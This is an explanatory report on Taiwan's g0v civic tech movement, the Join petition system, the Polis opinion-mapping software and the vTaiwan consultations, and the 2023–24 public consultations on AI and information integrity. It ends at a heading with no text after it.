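# Taiwan's digital democracy, the g0v movement and the Plurality vision for AI

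## How did Taiwan's civic hackers come to work with the government?

Digital democracy in Taiwan usually refers to a set of online tools and public offices through which residents petition ministries, comment on policy and look for agreement with one another. Much of it grew out of civic tech, the software and data projects that people, often volunteers, build to help citizens understand, influence or use government. The best-known community is g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a leaderless group that a handful of programmers started in 2012. One of its participants, the free-software programmer Audrey Tang, joined the cabinet in 2016. Tang and the economist E. Glen Weyl later wrote *Plurality*, a book that presents Taiwan's experience as a model for technology in general, including AI.

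Taiwan has about 23.5 million people and held its first direct presidential election in 1996, so its democracy and its public internet are roughly the same age. China claims the island as its territory, and a trade agreement with China set off the protest that brought the programmers and the ministers together.

### Forking the government

In October 2012 the Ministry of the Interior opened a website where people could look up the real sale prices of property, street by street, but it could not handle the traffic. Three days after the launch, four Google engineers in Taiwan put the same data on a working map. According to g0v's own history of the period, their budget was NT$500. Simon Chang, a minister who had once worked at Google, invited them to talk. The press then compared that figure with the cost of the official site, and relations worsened. On 14 November the ministry turned the street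 addresses on its pages into image files, which made them much harder to copy automatically. The engineers' map closed soon afterwards.

The same month, the government ran a 40-second advertisement for an economic plan, telling viewers that the plan was too complicated to explain and that they should just go along with it. The advertisement annoyed four programmers at a Yahoo coding contest so much that they dropped the shopping project they had come to build. Instead, they made a picture of the national budget, with each agency drawn as a shape sized by its spending, and asked visitors to rate the items and strike out any they thought were a rip-off. The project won NT$50,000. One of the four, Chia-liang Kao, registered the domain g0v.tw to keep it going. Government addresses in Taiwan end in gov.tw, so a visitor who changed the letter "o" to a zero could reach the volunteers' version of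 an official site.

Programmers call this a fork. Someone copies a project and takes the copy in a new direction, and the original's owners can merge the changes back in. In *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, the chapter on Taiwan in *Plurality*, Tang and Weyl write that the forked sites often became more popular than the originals and that ministers such as Chang began merging them. The property map fits that account only loosely. The ministry offered its price data for download in a limited form from July 2013 and without restrictions only in July 2015, long after the map had gone.

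g0v had more success with the Ministry of Education's standard Chinese dictionary, which has more than 160,000 entries. The ministry had barely upgraded the dictionary's website in seventeen years, and its terms forbade redistribution. At a g0v event in January 2013, more than thirty people worked overnight to extract the contents, and the next day they published the full data with prototype apps. They claimed fair use under Taiwanese copyright law and gave up all rights in their own work so that the ministry could use any of it. After some months the ministry accepted the fair use claim, then worked with the volunteers on dictionaries of Taiwanese Holo and Hakka.

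These events are hackathons, where people present a project, recruit helpers on the spot and build something by the end of the day. The four contest winners spent their prize on the first one, which filled an 80-seat hall at Academia Sinica, the national research academy, on 1 December 2012. Writers and designers came as well as coders. Between hackathons, an online registry lists each project's contact person and a few small tasks for newcomers. Kirby Wu, an early participant, set out the working rules in 2013: every project is independent, nobody represents g0v, and everything carries an open licence so that others can continue it.

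The licence rule matters because projects are often abandoned. Most projects proposed at g0v fail, and they attract no funding, government support or press, according to Sam Robbins in *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"*. Robbins coordinates projects at the Open Culture Foundation and writes as a participant. A network like this can produce a prototype overnight and bring many people to help in an emergency, but it cannot guarantee that a service will still be running in five years, and it has no authority over a ministry that changes its file format. Hirao (平尾, 2019), in *代議制のイノベーション*, a Japanese study of how citizens' deliberation can feed into lawmaking, adds that digital tools do little to ease the hardest work, such as finding the people a rule will affect and getting them to a meeting. Hirao argues that volunteers cannot do that work alone, partly because civil servants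 are the ones who know how to draft law.

Ministries published far more data as the decade went on, but this did not necessarily give citizens more say. Chen (2024), in *Strong or thin digital democracy?* (*Big Data & Society*), examined the open data policy through interviews, written records and the design of the government's data platform. Chen concluded that the policy served citizens who wanted to monitor the state and businesses that wanted to make money from the data, but never gave civil society groups or ordinary citizens an established place in government decisions. Robbins similarly complains that the government favoured data with commercial uses over data that could hold officials to account. Both criticisms concern open data, the part of the programme closest to g0v's original demand, so they don't show whether the later petition system did any better.

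### What g0v did in the Sunflower Movement

On 17 March 2014 the ruling Kuomintang tried to push a services trade agreement with China to the floor of parliament without the clause-by-clause review the parties had agreed on. The following evening students and civic groups climbed into the chamber and stayed until 10 April. They feared that the agreement would leave Taiwan open to Chinese pressure and called the government's handling of it a "black box". A rally on 30 March drew half a million people by the organisers' count and 116,000 by the police's. The occupiers left after the speaker promised that parliament would pass a law for monitoring such agreements before it took up this one, as Global Voices' *How Technology and Citizen Media Shaped Taiwan's Sunflower Movement* (2014) reported. The agreement never came into force.

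g0v did not lead the occupation. Tang had gone to a rally outside parliament on 18 March to help with a broadcast and, by Tang's own account, had no idea that some of the crowd meant to climb the wall. The broadcaster there had cameras and a computer but no working connection. Tang supplied a phone with fast mobile data, and a student who said he would not be needing his laptop that night lent it to bridge the two. In a later recollection published by PDIS, the government office Tang went on to run, Tang describes staying "maybe two or three hours".

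The rest was mostly infrastructure, which Tang describes day by day in *0th Sunflower Digital Camp*, a talk to a programmers' conference. Volunteers collected the video feeds on one page, g0v.today, typed and translated a running transcript, and took lunch orders through an online form. They also ran two 350-metre network cables to link the chamber with the crowds outside. g0v.today reached about half a million visitors after users of a popular bulletin board paid for front-page newspaper advertisements. Another site gave people their own legislator's phone number. On 1 April, after eight months of work, a third site went live where companies could check whether the trade agreement would affect them. When a group opposed to the occupation asked for help with its own broadcast, g0v helped, on the ground that g0v was neutral.

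The sequence of events doesn't show that the cameras kept people from getting hurt, as Tang hoped they had. Tang said that no violence followed once engineers from a research institute had covered the building's blind spots on 28 March. But the worst violence had come four days earlier and in another building, when police cleared protesters from the cabinet offices and more than 150 people were injured. Tang's later summaries also give more weight to deliberation. In one, held in the transcript archive SayIt, Tang describes g0v helping more than twenty civil society organisations to hold discussions and publishing the consensus each day. The 2014 talk mentions only a citizens' constitutional convention near the end, which g0v recorded, and two groups on an online decision-making platform. The livestream is well documented, but the picture of the occupation as a great deliberation comes more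 from hindsight.

### From the hackathon to the cabinet

Officials and g0v had dealt with each other before 2014, over property prices and the dictionary. Lee and Kuo (2024), in *Can Digital Democracy Guard Citizens' Safety?*, a study of Taiwan's pandemic measures, place the beginning of g0v after the Sunflower Movement, which is more than a year too late. The relationship changed after the Sunflower occupation, when Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio (a cabinet member with no ministry of her own), approached g0v. According to Hirao, the protest had shown her how far the government was from public opinion, so she pitched a project at a g0v hackathon and proposed that the two sides work on it together. This led in 2015 to vTaiwan, a consultation process that g0v volunteers run, which became known for using the opinion-mapping software Polis.

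In the summer of 2014, the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, held a series of citizens' conferences. One of the resulting agreements was to create an official website for petitions and regular public participation. The National Development Council, the government's planning agency, opened that site, Join, on 10 February 2015.

Tang was a minister without portfolio from 1 October 2016 to 27 August 2022, then Taiwan's first Minister of Digital Affairs until 20 May 2024, when a new president took office. Since October 2024 Tang has been an ambassador-at-large. As a minister, Tang recorded official meetings and put the transcripts online, much as g0v had done in the occupied chamber.

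The new minister's team, the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), found that Join was struggling. According to *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025), staff had only a fraction of their time for petitions and changed from one meeting to the next. The people who could run a discussion worked in different units from those who could record or explain it. Many petitions also needed several ministries, which had no shared way of handling them. Lin co-founded PDIS, so this is an insider's account, but it gives more procedural detail than most.

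PDIS's remedy was to give existing civil servants a new role. Ministries already had officers who dealt with parliament, and PDIS proposed a counterpart for the public. In November 2016 the premier ordered every agency to appoint at least one participation officer. If a petition collects 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible agency must answer within two months. Each month a small group of officers and PDIS staff draws up a shortlist, and all the participation officers vote on which cases deserve more than a written answer. Officers can also propose problems from their own agencies. The winning cases, three or four at a time, go to a one-day workshop with the petitioner, the officials and the people whom a change would affect. Each workshop takes one to three months of interviews and research to prepare. There had been 80 workshops by December 2020.

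A petition from the summer of 2017 shows how the process worked from start to finish. It asked for a ban on single-use tableware, passed 5,000 signatures and won the officers' vote. When the environment agency and the economics ministry contacted the petitioner, they found a 16-year-old who had written it as an assignment for a civics class. The workshop brought together environmental activists, street-food sellers and the manufacturers, who explained that they had gone into the business to protect public health when hepatitis B was common. Now that the disease was less common, they were already looking for new materials, and participants spent the afternoon session discussing what straws could be made of. The agency published a draft rule on 8 June 2018. From July 2019, some 8,000 businesses and institutions, including schools, department stores and fast-food chains, could no longer give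 plastic straws to customers eating in. The rule was much narrower than the ban the student had asked for, but it had the industry's cooperation. Berman and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million fewer straws a year.

A complaint about the "explosively user-hostile" tax-filing software was handled the same way but met more resistance. PDIS's *How is the new tax filing website made?* records that finance officials objected at one meeting that tax was too specialised for outsiders to design the public side of the system, and that if a private version caused a dispute, nobody would know who was responsible. Users and designers still made paper mock-ups of new screens over several workshops, and the ministry's contractor launched a rebuilt system for the 2018 season. In a poll by an information-services company, 77% of online filers said they now finished within 20 minutes.

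Cases like these are a small share of all petitions. Of the 9,228 petitions filed between 2015 and 2020, 210 (2.3%) reached the threshold. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 had reached it, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, which found the ministries' replies generally thorough but noted that petitioners and officials have little real exchange on the site itself. Petitions that reach the threshold receive an answer, but the ministry can refuse the request.

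Chen compared 262 petitions in *When does digital democracy work?* and found that their subject greatly affected whether they succeeded. Petitions tended to succeed in fields where new issues keep coming up, or where the main interest groups already share the government's aims. They rarely changed policy where the government and social groups were in open conflict or where experts dominated the decisions. The straw rule fits this pattern well, since even the manufacturers wanted change. The tax software petition is also consistent with it, even though experts dominate tax policy, because it asked only for a usable form. So Join seems to work best when nobody in power is determined to block the change.

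Its users also differ from the general population. In a 2020 survey by the National Development Council, 82.6% of active users were between 20 and 49, 75.6% had at least a bachelor's degree and 78.3% lived in urban areas. Tang told visitors in October 2019 that the site had around 10 million unique visitors, almost half the country (SayIt, 2019). That figure counts everyone who opened the site, whether or not they took part in a decision.

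### Rumours and jokes

Taiwan was the country most targeted by foreign disinformation between 2000 and 2021, according to a comparison of 202 countries by the research project V-Dem, cited in The Diplomat's *Confronting Digital Authoritarianism Through Digital Democracy* (2024). Investigators cannot always trace the material to China. Much of it circulates in private chats on the messaging app LINE, where newspapers and ministries cannot see it. Cofacts, a g0v project, tries to fill that gap.

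Someone who receives a doubtful message can forward it to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a public database for the message and sends back any reply that volunteers have already written. If there is none, the user can add the message to the database for a volunteer to answer. Anyone can write a reply, labelling the kind of message it answers and listing sources. In a reply about filing taxes online, for example, a contributor named 黃建維 (Huang) marked the message as containing personal opinion, advised people to download the software only from the government's site and to beware of phishing, and linked to two official tax pages. Every reply is free to copy under an open licence.

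A doctor's reply on a medical rumour has no more weight in this system than anyone else's, and the team does not delete wrong replies. Robbins reports that the designers chose this because they think a democratic process should privilege nobody, and that other people in Taiwanese tech dispute that choice. The objection is especially serious for health rumours, because the user gets an argument with links but still has to judge whether the writer knew anything about the subject.

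Ministries took a different approach, which Tang called "humor over rumor". They aimed to answer a false story within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 words and with two funny pictures, so that people would share the correction because it was funny. In February 2020 a rumour spread that mask factories were using up the raw material for toilet paper, and shoppers began to hoard toilet rolls. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, posted a cartoon of himself wiggling his behind, with the message that everyone has only one pair of buttocks and a note that masks and toilet paper are made from different materials.

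The cartoon spread widely, but it is unclear whether it made people less likely to believe the rumour. Speed and shares measure only how many people a correction reached. Measuring its effect on belief would require a comparison with people who never saw the joke, but the method's fame rests on anecdotes like this one. V-Dem's ranking does not settle the question either, because it measures how much disinformation foreign governments aim at Taiwan, not how well the replies work. The idea is plausible and inexpensive, but it has not been proven to be an effective defence.

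### The mask map and the state's other tools

Masks ran short in Taiwan at the start of 2020. Howard Wu, an engineer in Tainan, made a map where people could report which convenience stores still had them. Within days, the government began rationing masks through pharmacies to people who presented their national health insurance cards, and it released each pharmacy's stock as open data. Volunteers from g0v and elsewhere used the data to build many maps and chatbots. This repeated what g0v had done with its 2012 fork, except that the state now deliberately supplied the data in machine-readable form.

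At best, the map saved people wasted trips, spread out the queues and let anyone check that masks were being rationed fairly, which may have calmed a nervous public. It did not increase the supply of masks. Robbins thinks the map mattered less to Taiwan's success against the virus than most retellings imply. That seems right, because border controls, quarantine and the rationing itself are much more likely explanations. The map is better evidence of how quickly officials and volunteers could work together by then.

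The government also collected data about people during the pandemic. From January 2020 an "electronic fence" monitored people in home quarantine, and from May 2021 people sent a text message when they entered a shop or restaurant so that contact tracers could later find them. The codes they scanned to send the message, or at least the proposal for them, also came from g0v. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates the others, reported in 2022 that officials had introduced some of these measures hastily, before issuing proper guidance, and might have violated the rights of the people they monitored. It also found that they had relied too heavily on general clauses in the law. Lee and Kuo, who summarise the report, worry that emergency powers like these become normal.

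This is Robbins's strongest reason for disliking the phrase "digital democracy". Every democracy now uses digital tools, and Taiwanese candidates were already posting on bulletin boards in the 1990s, so the phrase does not distinguish a petition system from a tax website or a tracking programme. Robbins prefers "open government", which at least commits its users to transparency, participation and accountability, and admires the participation officers more than any of the software. Changing the name would not settle much on its own, because open data is clearly a form of open government, yet *Strong or thin digital democracy?* found that it left citizens as outside observers.

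Robbins's argument is stronger on electronic identity cards, a case the success stories seldom mention. President Tsai Ing-wen's government planned to replace paper identity cards with electronic ones. The new cards would have looked technologically impressive, but critics asked how the state would store and control the personal data behind them. Robbins judges that the government had not thought seriously about this, and that any leak could therefore do far more harm than under the old system. Pressure from civil society stopped the plan, and as of May 2022 it was stalled indefinitely.

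## How do Polis and vTaiwan work, and did they change policy?

vTaiwan's international reputation rests largely on one case, a 2015 consultation about the ride-hailing company Uber, and on Polis, the software that collected the public's opinions.

### From votes to opinion groups

Colin Megill and a couple of friends in Seattle created Polis after the Occupy and Arab Spring protests of 2011. An organiser sets a topic and writes some statements to start the discussion. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Tang said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that people have much less reason to troll without replies.

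The developers describe the rest of the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The software keeps the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so most of the table is usually empty, and Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

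A table with 100 statements has 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture. Polis reduces them to two by principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which the votes differ most. This places each participant on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle, so the software moves them outwards again. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they otherwise would. The map is still a drastic simplification. In the Uber consultation, its two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in the votes.

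Polis then divides the map into opinion groups with a method called k-means. The method places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group and repeats the last two steps. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups. The display changes only after a new number comes out best four times in a row. Since none of this uses the wording of the statements, Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without adaptation.

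### What the consensus score rewards

The groups matter because Polis uses them to look for common ground. For each group, it takes the number of people who agree with a statement, adds one, and divides by the group's votes on that statement plus two. It then multiplies the results together:

group-informed consensus = (agrees₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agrees₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

*Group Informed Consensus*, documentation from Polis's developers at the Computational Democracy Project, gives the same formula. The extra one and two make a group count as one half until someone in it votes.

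Suppose 100 people have all voted on two statements, and Polis has put 90 of them in one group and 10 in the other.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 1 | 81 | 81/92 × 2/12 ≈ 0.15 |
| Y | 60 | 7 | 67 | 61/92 × 8/12 ≈ 0.44 |

Statement X would win an ordinary vote, but Y scores far higher because most people in both groups accept it. The developers want a small group to be able to hold back something it is united against, as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

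That protection depends on how the software groups people. If it had split the same 100 people into two mixed groups of 50, X would score about 0.64 and Y would stay at 0.44, although nobody had changed a vote. The documentation says the score can vary a great deal with the grouping, and *Opinion Group*, another page of the Computational Democracy Project's documentation, says there is no one "right way" to find groups. *Community by Design* (2025) calls the formula "largely ad hoc", though it also says the formula captures a crucial goal.

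Researchers call that goal bridging, which means finding statements that people support even though they otherwise disagree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did not bridge significantly better in any of four Polis datasets, measuring bridging by the agreement rate in whichever of two groups agreed with a statement less. This addresses a common worry that vague statements will do best because everyone can read them in their own way.

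Participants can agree on a clear statement without settling the main dispute. When the government used Polis to discuss a petition for caning drunk drivers and other offenders, participants split into supporters, opponents and people who thought caning too light a punishment. The statements they agreed on concerned prevention, such as alcohol locks for cars. MIT Technology Review took this to mean that people had realised caning was the wrong question. They may have, but they still had not agreed on whether to cane offenders, which was what the petition was about. Polis also records a mild preference and a passionate one as the same vote.

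### How far to trust the map

For *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Gelauff collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous result and the export contains only the final state. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. These differences show that the outcome depends on the earlier calculations, though the new numbers are not necessarily better.

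The software also sorts participants into at least two groups every time, so a public that broadly agrees will still appear divided. It reported exactly two groups in three quarters of the conversations.

Polis also controls which statement each person sees next. Until January 2018, every statement had the same chance of appearing. Since then, the intended rule has favoured statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejected, and after thirty votes, 961 times. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug disabled the rule and gave all statements an equal chance again.

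These findings seriously weaken any claim that a Polis map shows how many camps a society contains. The votes themselves don't depend on how the software grouped people, so if 90% of those who saw a statement agreed with it, that result still holds. But an unpopular objection may never reach the people who would have supported it, and the discussion may look more harmonious than the public is. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff suggests that conversations held during the bug could show how much of this tilt toward agreement comes from the rule.

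In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) found virtually no research on which algorithms platforms such as Polis should use. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object to relying on a single division of people into groups. They propose instead dividing people by each statement in turn, into those who accept it and those who don't, and averaging a statement's score over all these divisions.

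They tried this on approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, in which people could approve of several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, spread across the political spectrum, but the Polis score ranked him 11th of 12. The ranking also became unreliable when the researchers hid more than half of the votes, and the typical Polis dataset has only 15.5% of the possible votes. This second test is probably too harsh, because with 12 candidates, 15.5% is about two votes per person. Polis requires seven, and participants in a typical real conversation cast about 30 each.

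In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised trial comparing short summaries produced by Polis with those from two other methods, one from computational social choice, the mathematical study of voting, and one based on the structure of arguments. Gelauff reports that a nationally representative sample felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one. This fits the earlier theoretical criticism in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) that Polis cannot guarantee a representative summary. An organiser could fix this without changing how people vote, since a different method can summarise the same votes.

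### The Uber consultation

vTaiwan uses Polis in only one stage. Organisers first choose an issue and explain it to the public, then use Polis to collect opinions online. The people affected then meet officials and experts face to face, and the government may turn the result into a regulation or a bill.

In 2015 Uber was letting drivers in Taiwan carry passengers in private cars, and taxi drivers said the company was breaking the law. vTaiwan asked the public whether Uber's service, UberX, needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. Voting ran from 15 July to 14 August 2015; Gelauff incorrectly dates it to 2018. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes in *Sorting a Public*, or about 27 votes per participant. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach people of both sexes and from different places,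 but the participants were not a random sample of the public.

In the best-known account, from MIT Technology Review, the participants divided within days into a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group about twice its size. Each group then tried to win more support by writing statements about shared concerns, such as passenger safety and insurance. They ended with seven statements that almost everyone approved, including calls for fair regulation, registration of private passenger vehicles and freedom for drivers to join several fleets and platforms.

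Moats and Tseng's day-by-day reconstruction of the consultation makes the process look less spontaneous. Some of the common ground was there from the start. On 30 June, two weeks before voting opened, a moderator posted statements proposing that Uber drivers have insurance, that Uber pay tax and that drivers be able to work for different companies. During the vote, moderators deleted some statements and rewrote others, usually because they were long or unclear. The statement that drew the most disagreement, which moderators did not delete, was that the government should simply stop Uber's business and that citizens did not need to give their opinions.

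The software reported four groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third. The statements turned into a more direct argument about whether Uber was good or bad only after that. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps may have hardened the division, but they cannot separate this effect from a split that was already forming. People could answer the question with yes or no, which may also have encouraged two sides. By the end, the pro-Uber group seemed larger, and many people in each group had agreed with statements the other side liked. The rule that favours agreeable statements did not exist yet, so it cannot explain this overlap.

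Tang, who was not yet a minister, brought the results to a livestreamed meeting with Uber, taxi drivers, officials and experts. The transport ministry then revised several clauses of its rules and, in October 2016, introduced a new kind of licensed taxi that passengers book through an app and that does not have to be yellow.

Uber did not accept these terms at first. The government raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, and the company suspended its service in February 2017. It returned in April with licensed car-rental firms as partners. Taxi drivers complained that the rental cars were operating as taxis, and in 2019 the ministry required such cars to charge by the hour or the day. Uber's drivers protested, and the company moved its business to licensed taxis.

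The consultation did not settle the conflict in 2015, but it anticipated much of the eventual settlement, in which Uber works with licensed, insured drivers and competes with ordinary taxis. The government needed heavy fines and another change of rules to get there, and pressure from taxi drivers might have produced something similar without any consultation. The case is good evidence that vTaiwan could find terms most participants would accept, but much weaker evidence that finding them resolved the dispute.

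### Did it produce 26 laws?

vTaiwan has engaged more than 200,000 participants and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, according to Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*. MIT Technology Review gave the same two numbers in August 2018, but there the 26 were cases that vTaiwan had discussed. vTaiwan's own website said that 80% of them had led to "decisive government action", which would be about 21 cases and need not mean a law. Somewhere in the retelling, it seems, cases became legislation. The fact that the total stayed at 26 for seven years also suggests that vTaiwan had few later successes.

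The figure of 200,000 is also hard to interpret. It averages about 7,700 people for each of the 26 cases, more than four times as many as voted in the Uber case. It probably includes people who only visited the site or watched a meeting.

Some consultations led to law. One resulted in an act that created a "fintech sandbox", where companies can try out new financial services on a small scale despite Taiwan's strict rules. Another, on selling alcohol online, produced a draft bill that never became law. The finance ministry had been stuck on the question for about four years because social groups feared that children would be able to buy alcohol. In March 2016 about 450 people joined a vTaiwan discussion, and within weeks they had recommended limiting sales to a few platforms, accepting only credit cards and having customers collect their orders at convenience stores. The government put these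 ideas into a draft bill by late April, but President Tsai's administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills.

The government did not have to follow vTaiwan's recommendations, or even answer them. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says the responsible officials must take part and that PDIS, Tang's office in the government, runs the process. This seems to confuse vTaiwan with the participation officers, who handle petitions on Join. In 2018 g0v volunteers were running vTaiwan, and the government could ignore it. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped set it up, called it "a tiger without teeth". Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said it was not a priority for the government and had at times come "close to death".

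Critics also objected to the choice of topics. The Tsai government used vTaiwan only for digital-economy issues. Chia-liang Kao, the g0v co-founder, thought it should have tried pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people. He warned that if governments kept ignoring the recommendations, the process could become "openwashing", a show of transparency with no effect on decisions.

Tang answered that vTaiwan was designed for new issues that only a few early adopters understand, such as financial technology. People who care about digital issues are also the most likely to be comfortable with an online discussion. For other subjects, Tang pointed to Join, which attracts an older and less technical public and is run by career civil servants. Tang also supported a bill that never passed. It would have required the government to support open discussion of digital-economy issues, but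 left unclear how much weight the results would carry.

The case for giving vTaiwan binding power is weaker than vTaiwan's critics suggest. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that systems like Polis should help the public understand itself and should not make binding decisions, because their results depend on design choices that could reasonably have been different. In the Uber survey, for example, participants chose to take part, moderators edited the statements, and the groups changed from one day to the next. Requiring a reasoned reply, as Join's petitions do, would avoid these problems and still make the results harder for ministers to ignore.

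Even with such a duty, vTaiwan would still need people to organise the discussions. It relies on volunteers for that, and Hirao doubted that they could do it alone. By 2021 the developers of Polis were describing Join as vTaiwan's successor. But vTaiwan has not closed, and in 2025 Yang and Bachmann presented it as an active, citizen-led process. Their most recent example is a December 2024 roundtable on AI regulation, which vTaiwan held with the Taiwan Network Information Center, the body that manages Taiwan's internet addresses.

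People now use Polis in many other countries. Among the conversations that Gelauff could match to a country, Slovakia had the most, with 22, and Taiwan was not in the top ten. The count includes only conversations that Gelauff could find online, so it is a rough guide to where people use the software.

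## What happened when the public was asked how AI should behave?

An alignment assembly is a public consultation, online or in person, on how AI should behave or be governed. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system act as people intend, and CIP argues that a few companies should not decide alone what people intend. An assembly can use Polis, a workshop or a survey, as long as the results go to someone who builds or regulates AI.

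Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which Tang then headed, became CIP's partner in May 2023. MODA's *Alignment Assemblies* says the ministry hoped to find a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI and pass it on to policymakers and developers. Tang and CIP had already held a trial that March alongside the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting of governments. Tang said in a transcript on archive.tw that delegates there largely agreed that information integrity had to come first, because a society that can no longer coordinate cannot deal with any other danger. Information integrity became the subject of the ministry's main poll a year later.

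### The workshops of 2023

The ministry first collected opinions on its own Polis site and sorted them into six themes, including data openness, intellectual property and education. A team from National Chengchi University then ran a workshop in Taipei in August and another in Tainan in September. According to MODA's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, participants asked whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. Most groups in one session wanted AI output to be traceable, and participants in the other strongly recommended compulsory marks on AI-made work. They also discussed whether the ministry's next ideas contest, the Ideathon, should judge entries made with AI separately.

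Most participants had taken part in the Ideathon and volunteered, and the rest were experts the organisers invited. Designers were heavily over-represented. The organisers acknowledged that many people knew too little about AI's practical limits to discuss them in depth, and suggested narrower topics for future events.

In the same transcript, Tang goes further and says the workshops' recommendations contributed to a "constitutional document", a list of principles for training TAIDE, the government-backed Taiwanese language model. Tang says this aligned the model to the people of Taipei and Tainan. The workshops may well have produced useful principles, but the participants were contest volunteers and invited experts, who do not represent the residents of two cities well.

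The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, used its tool Talk to the City to turn the open data from the online discussion into an interactive report. The tool uses a large language model to restate each comment or transcript passage as one or more short claims, group the claims into topics, and summarize each topic. Readers can trace each summary back to the original words. Unlike Polis, which needs votes, Talk to the City can work from ordinary speech. Tang said that senior researchers used to need about a month for this kind of analysis.

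Each step can go wrong. The model may turn a hesitant remark into a firm claim, miss sarcasm, or merge two claims whose small difference mattered to the speakers. One talkative person can make a topic look popular. Links to the original words help readers catch a distorted claim, but not an objection that the model left out. The tool can also suggest statements that people on both sides of a disagreement might accept, but these are guesses until people vote on them.

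### The deliberative poll of March 2024

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. MODA commissioned one for 23 March 2024, and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it with Stanford University. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the poll's four questions. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The other three were about how large platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise standards.

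The organisers sent 200,000 text messages from 111, a number reserved for the government, and received 1,760 valid replies, or just under 1%. From these they chose a sample to match the population by age, sex and region. 447 people attended in 44 online groups, 12 of them made up of people who worked in digital fields. Stanford's software managed speaking time, encouraged quiet members and transcribed the discussion, so the groups needed no human moderators. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

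The organisers invited people by random text message, but 99 in 100 did not reply, so the participants were not a random sample. According to MODA's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 92.7% of them used a computer or the internet at work, compared with a target of 53.6% based on the national workforce. About 88% had at least a college degree. The organisers weighted the answers by age, sex and region, which would not correct for the differences in education or computer use. Tang nevertheless told British officials that the group was statistically representative and that this gave legislators confidence in the result.

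The survey asked people to rate each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as agreement. These are some of the results:

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
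| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Trust in the Ministry of Digital Affairs | 59.0% | 68.2% | +9.2 |

Large majorities gave both the platforms and the government "primary" responsibility, so the survey did not settle its first question. Nearly all the proposals were also very popular before the discussion. Ministers could have learned from an ordinary survey that about nine in ten people wanted fines, and discussion slightly reduced participants' support for them.

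The result on algorithm disclosure is the exception, and the best evidence that the discussion changed people's minds. Participants may have come to think that disclosure would help manipulators, or that few users would understand what the platforms published. The percentages cannot show which argument persuaded them, or whether the briefing materials favored one side.

Trust in the ministry rose, but trust in scholars and experts also rose, by 9.8 points. This may be because people feel warmer towards those who invite them and listen to them for an afternoon. To separate that effect from the effect of the arguments, the organisers would have needed to survey a similar group who did not take part.

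The ministry set the topic, and participants rated proposals that the project team had prepared, so the common objection that the sponsor chooses the questions clearly applies here. Another common objection is that the sponsor can ignore the answers, but the ministry did take the results to the companies. It met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April, and Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit their language models to the government's new AI evaluation centre, according to MODA's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*. The companies also presented ways of detecting and labelling AI-generated content, though they had already introduced or planned these.

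### Did the poll lead to the anti-fraud law?

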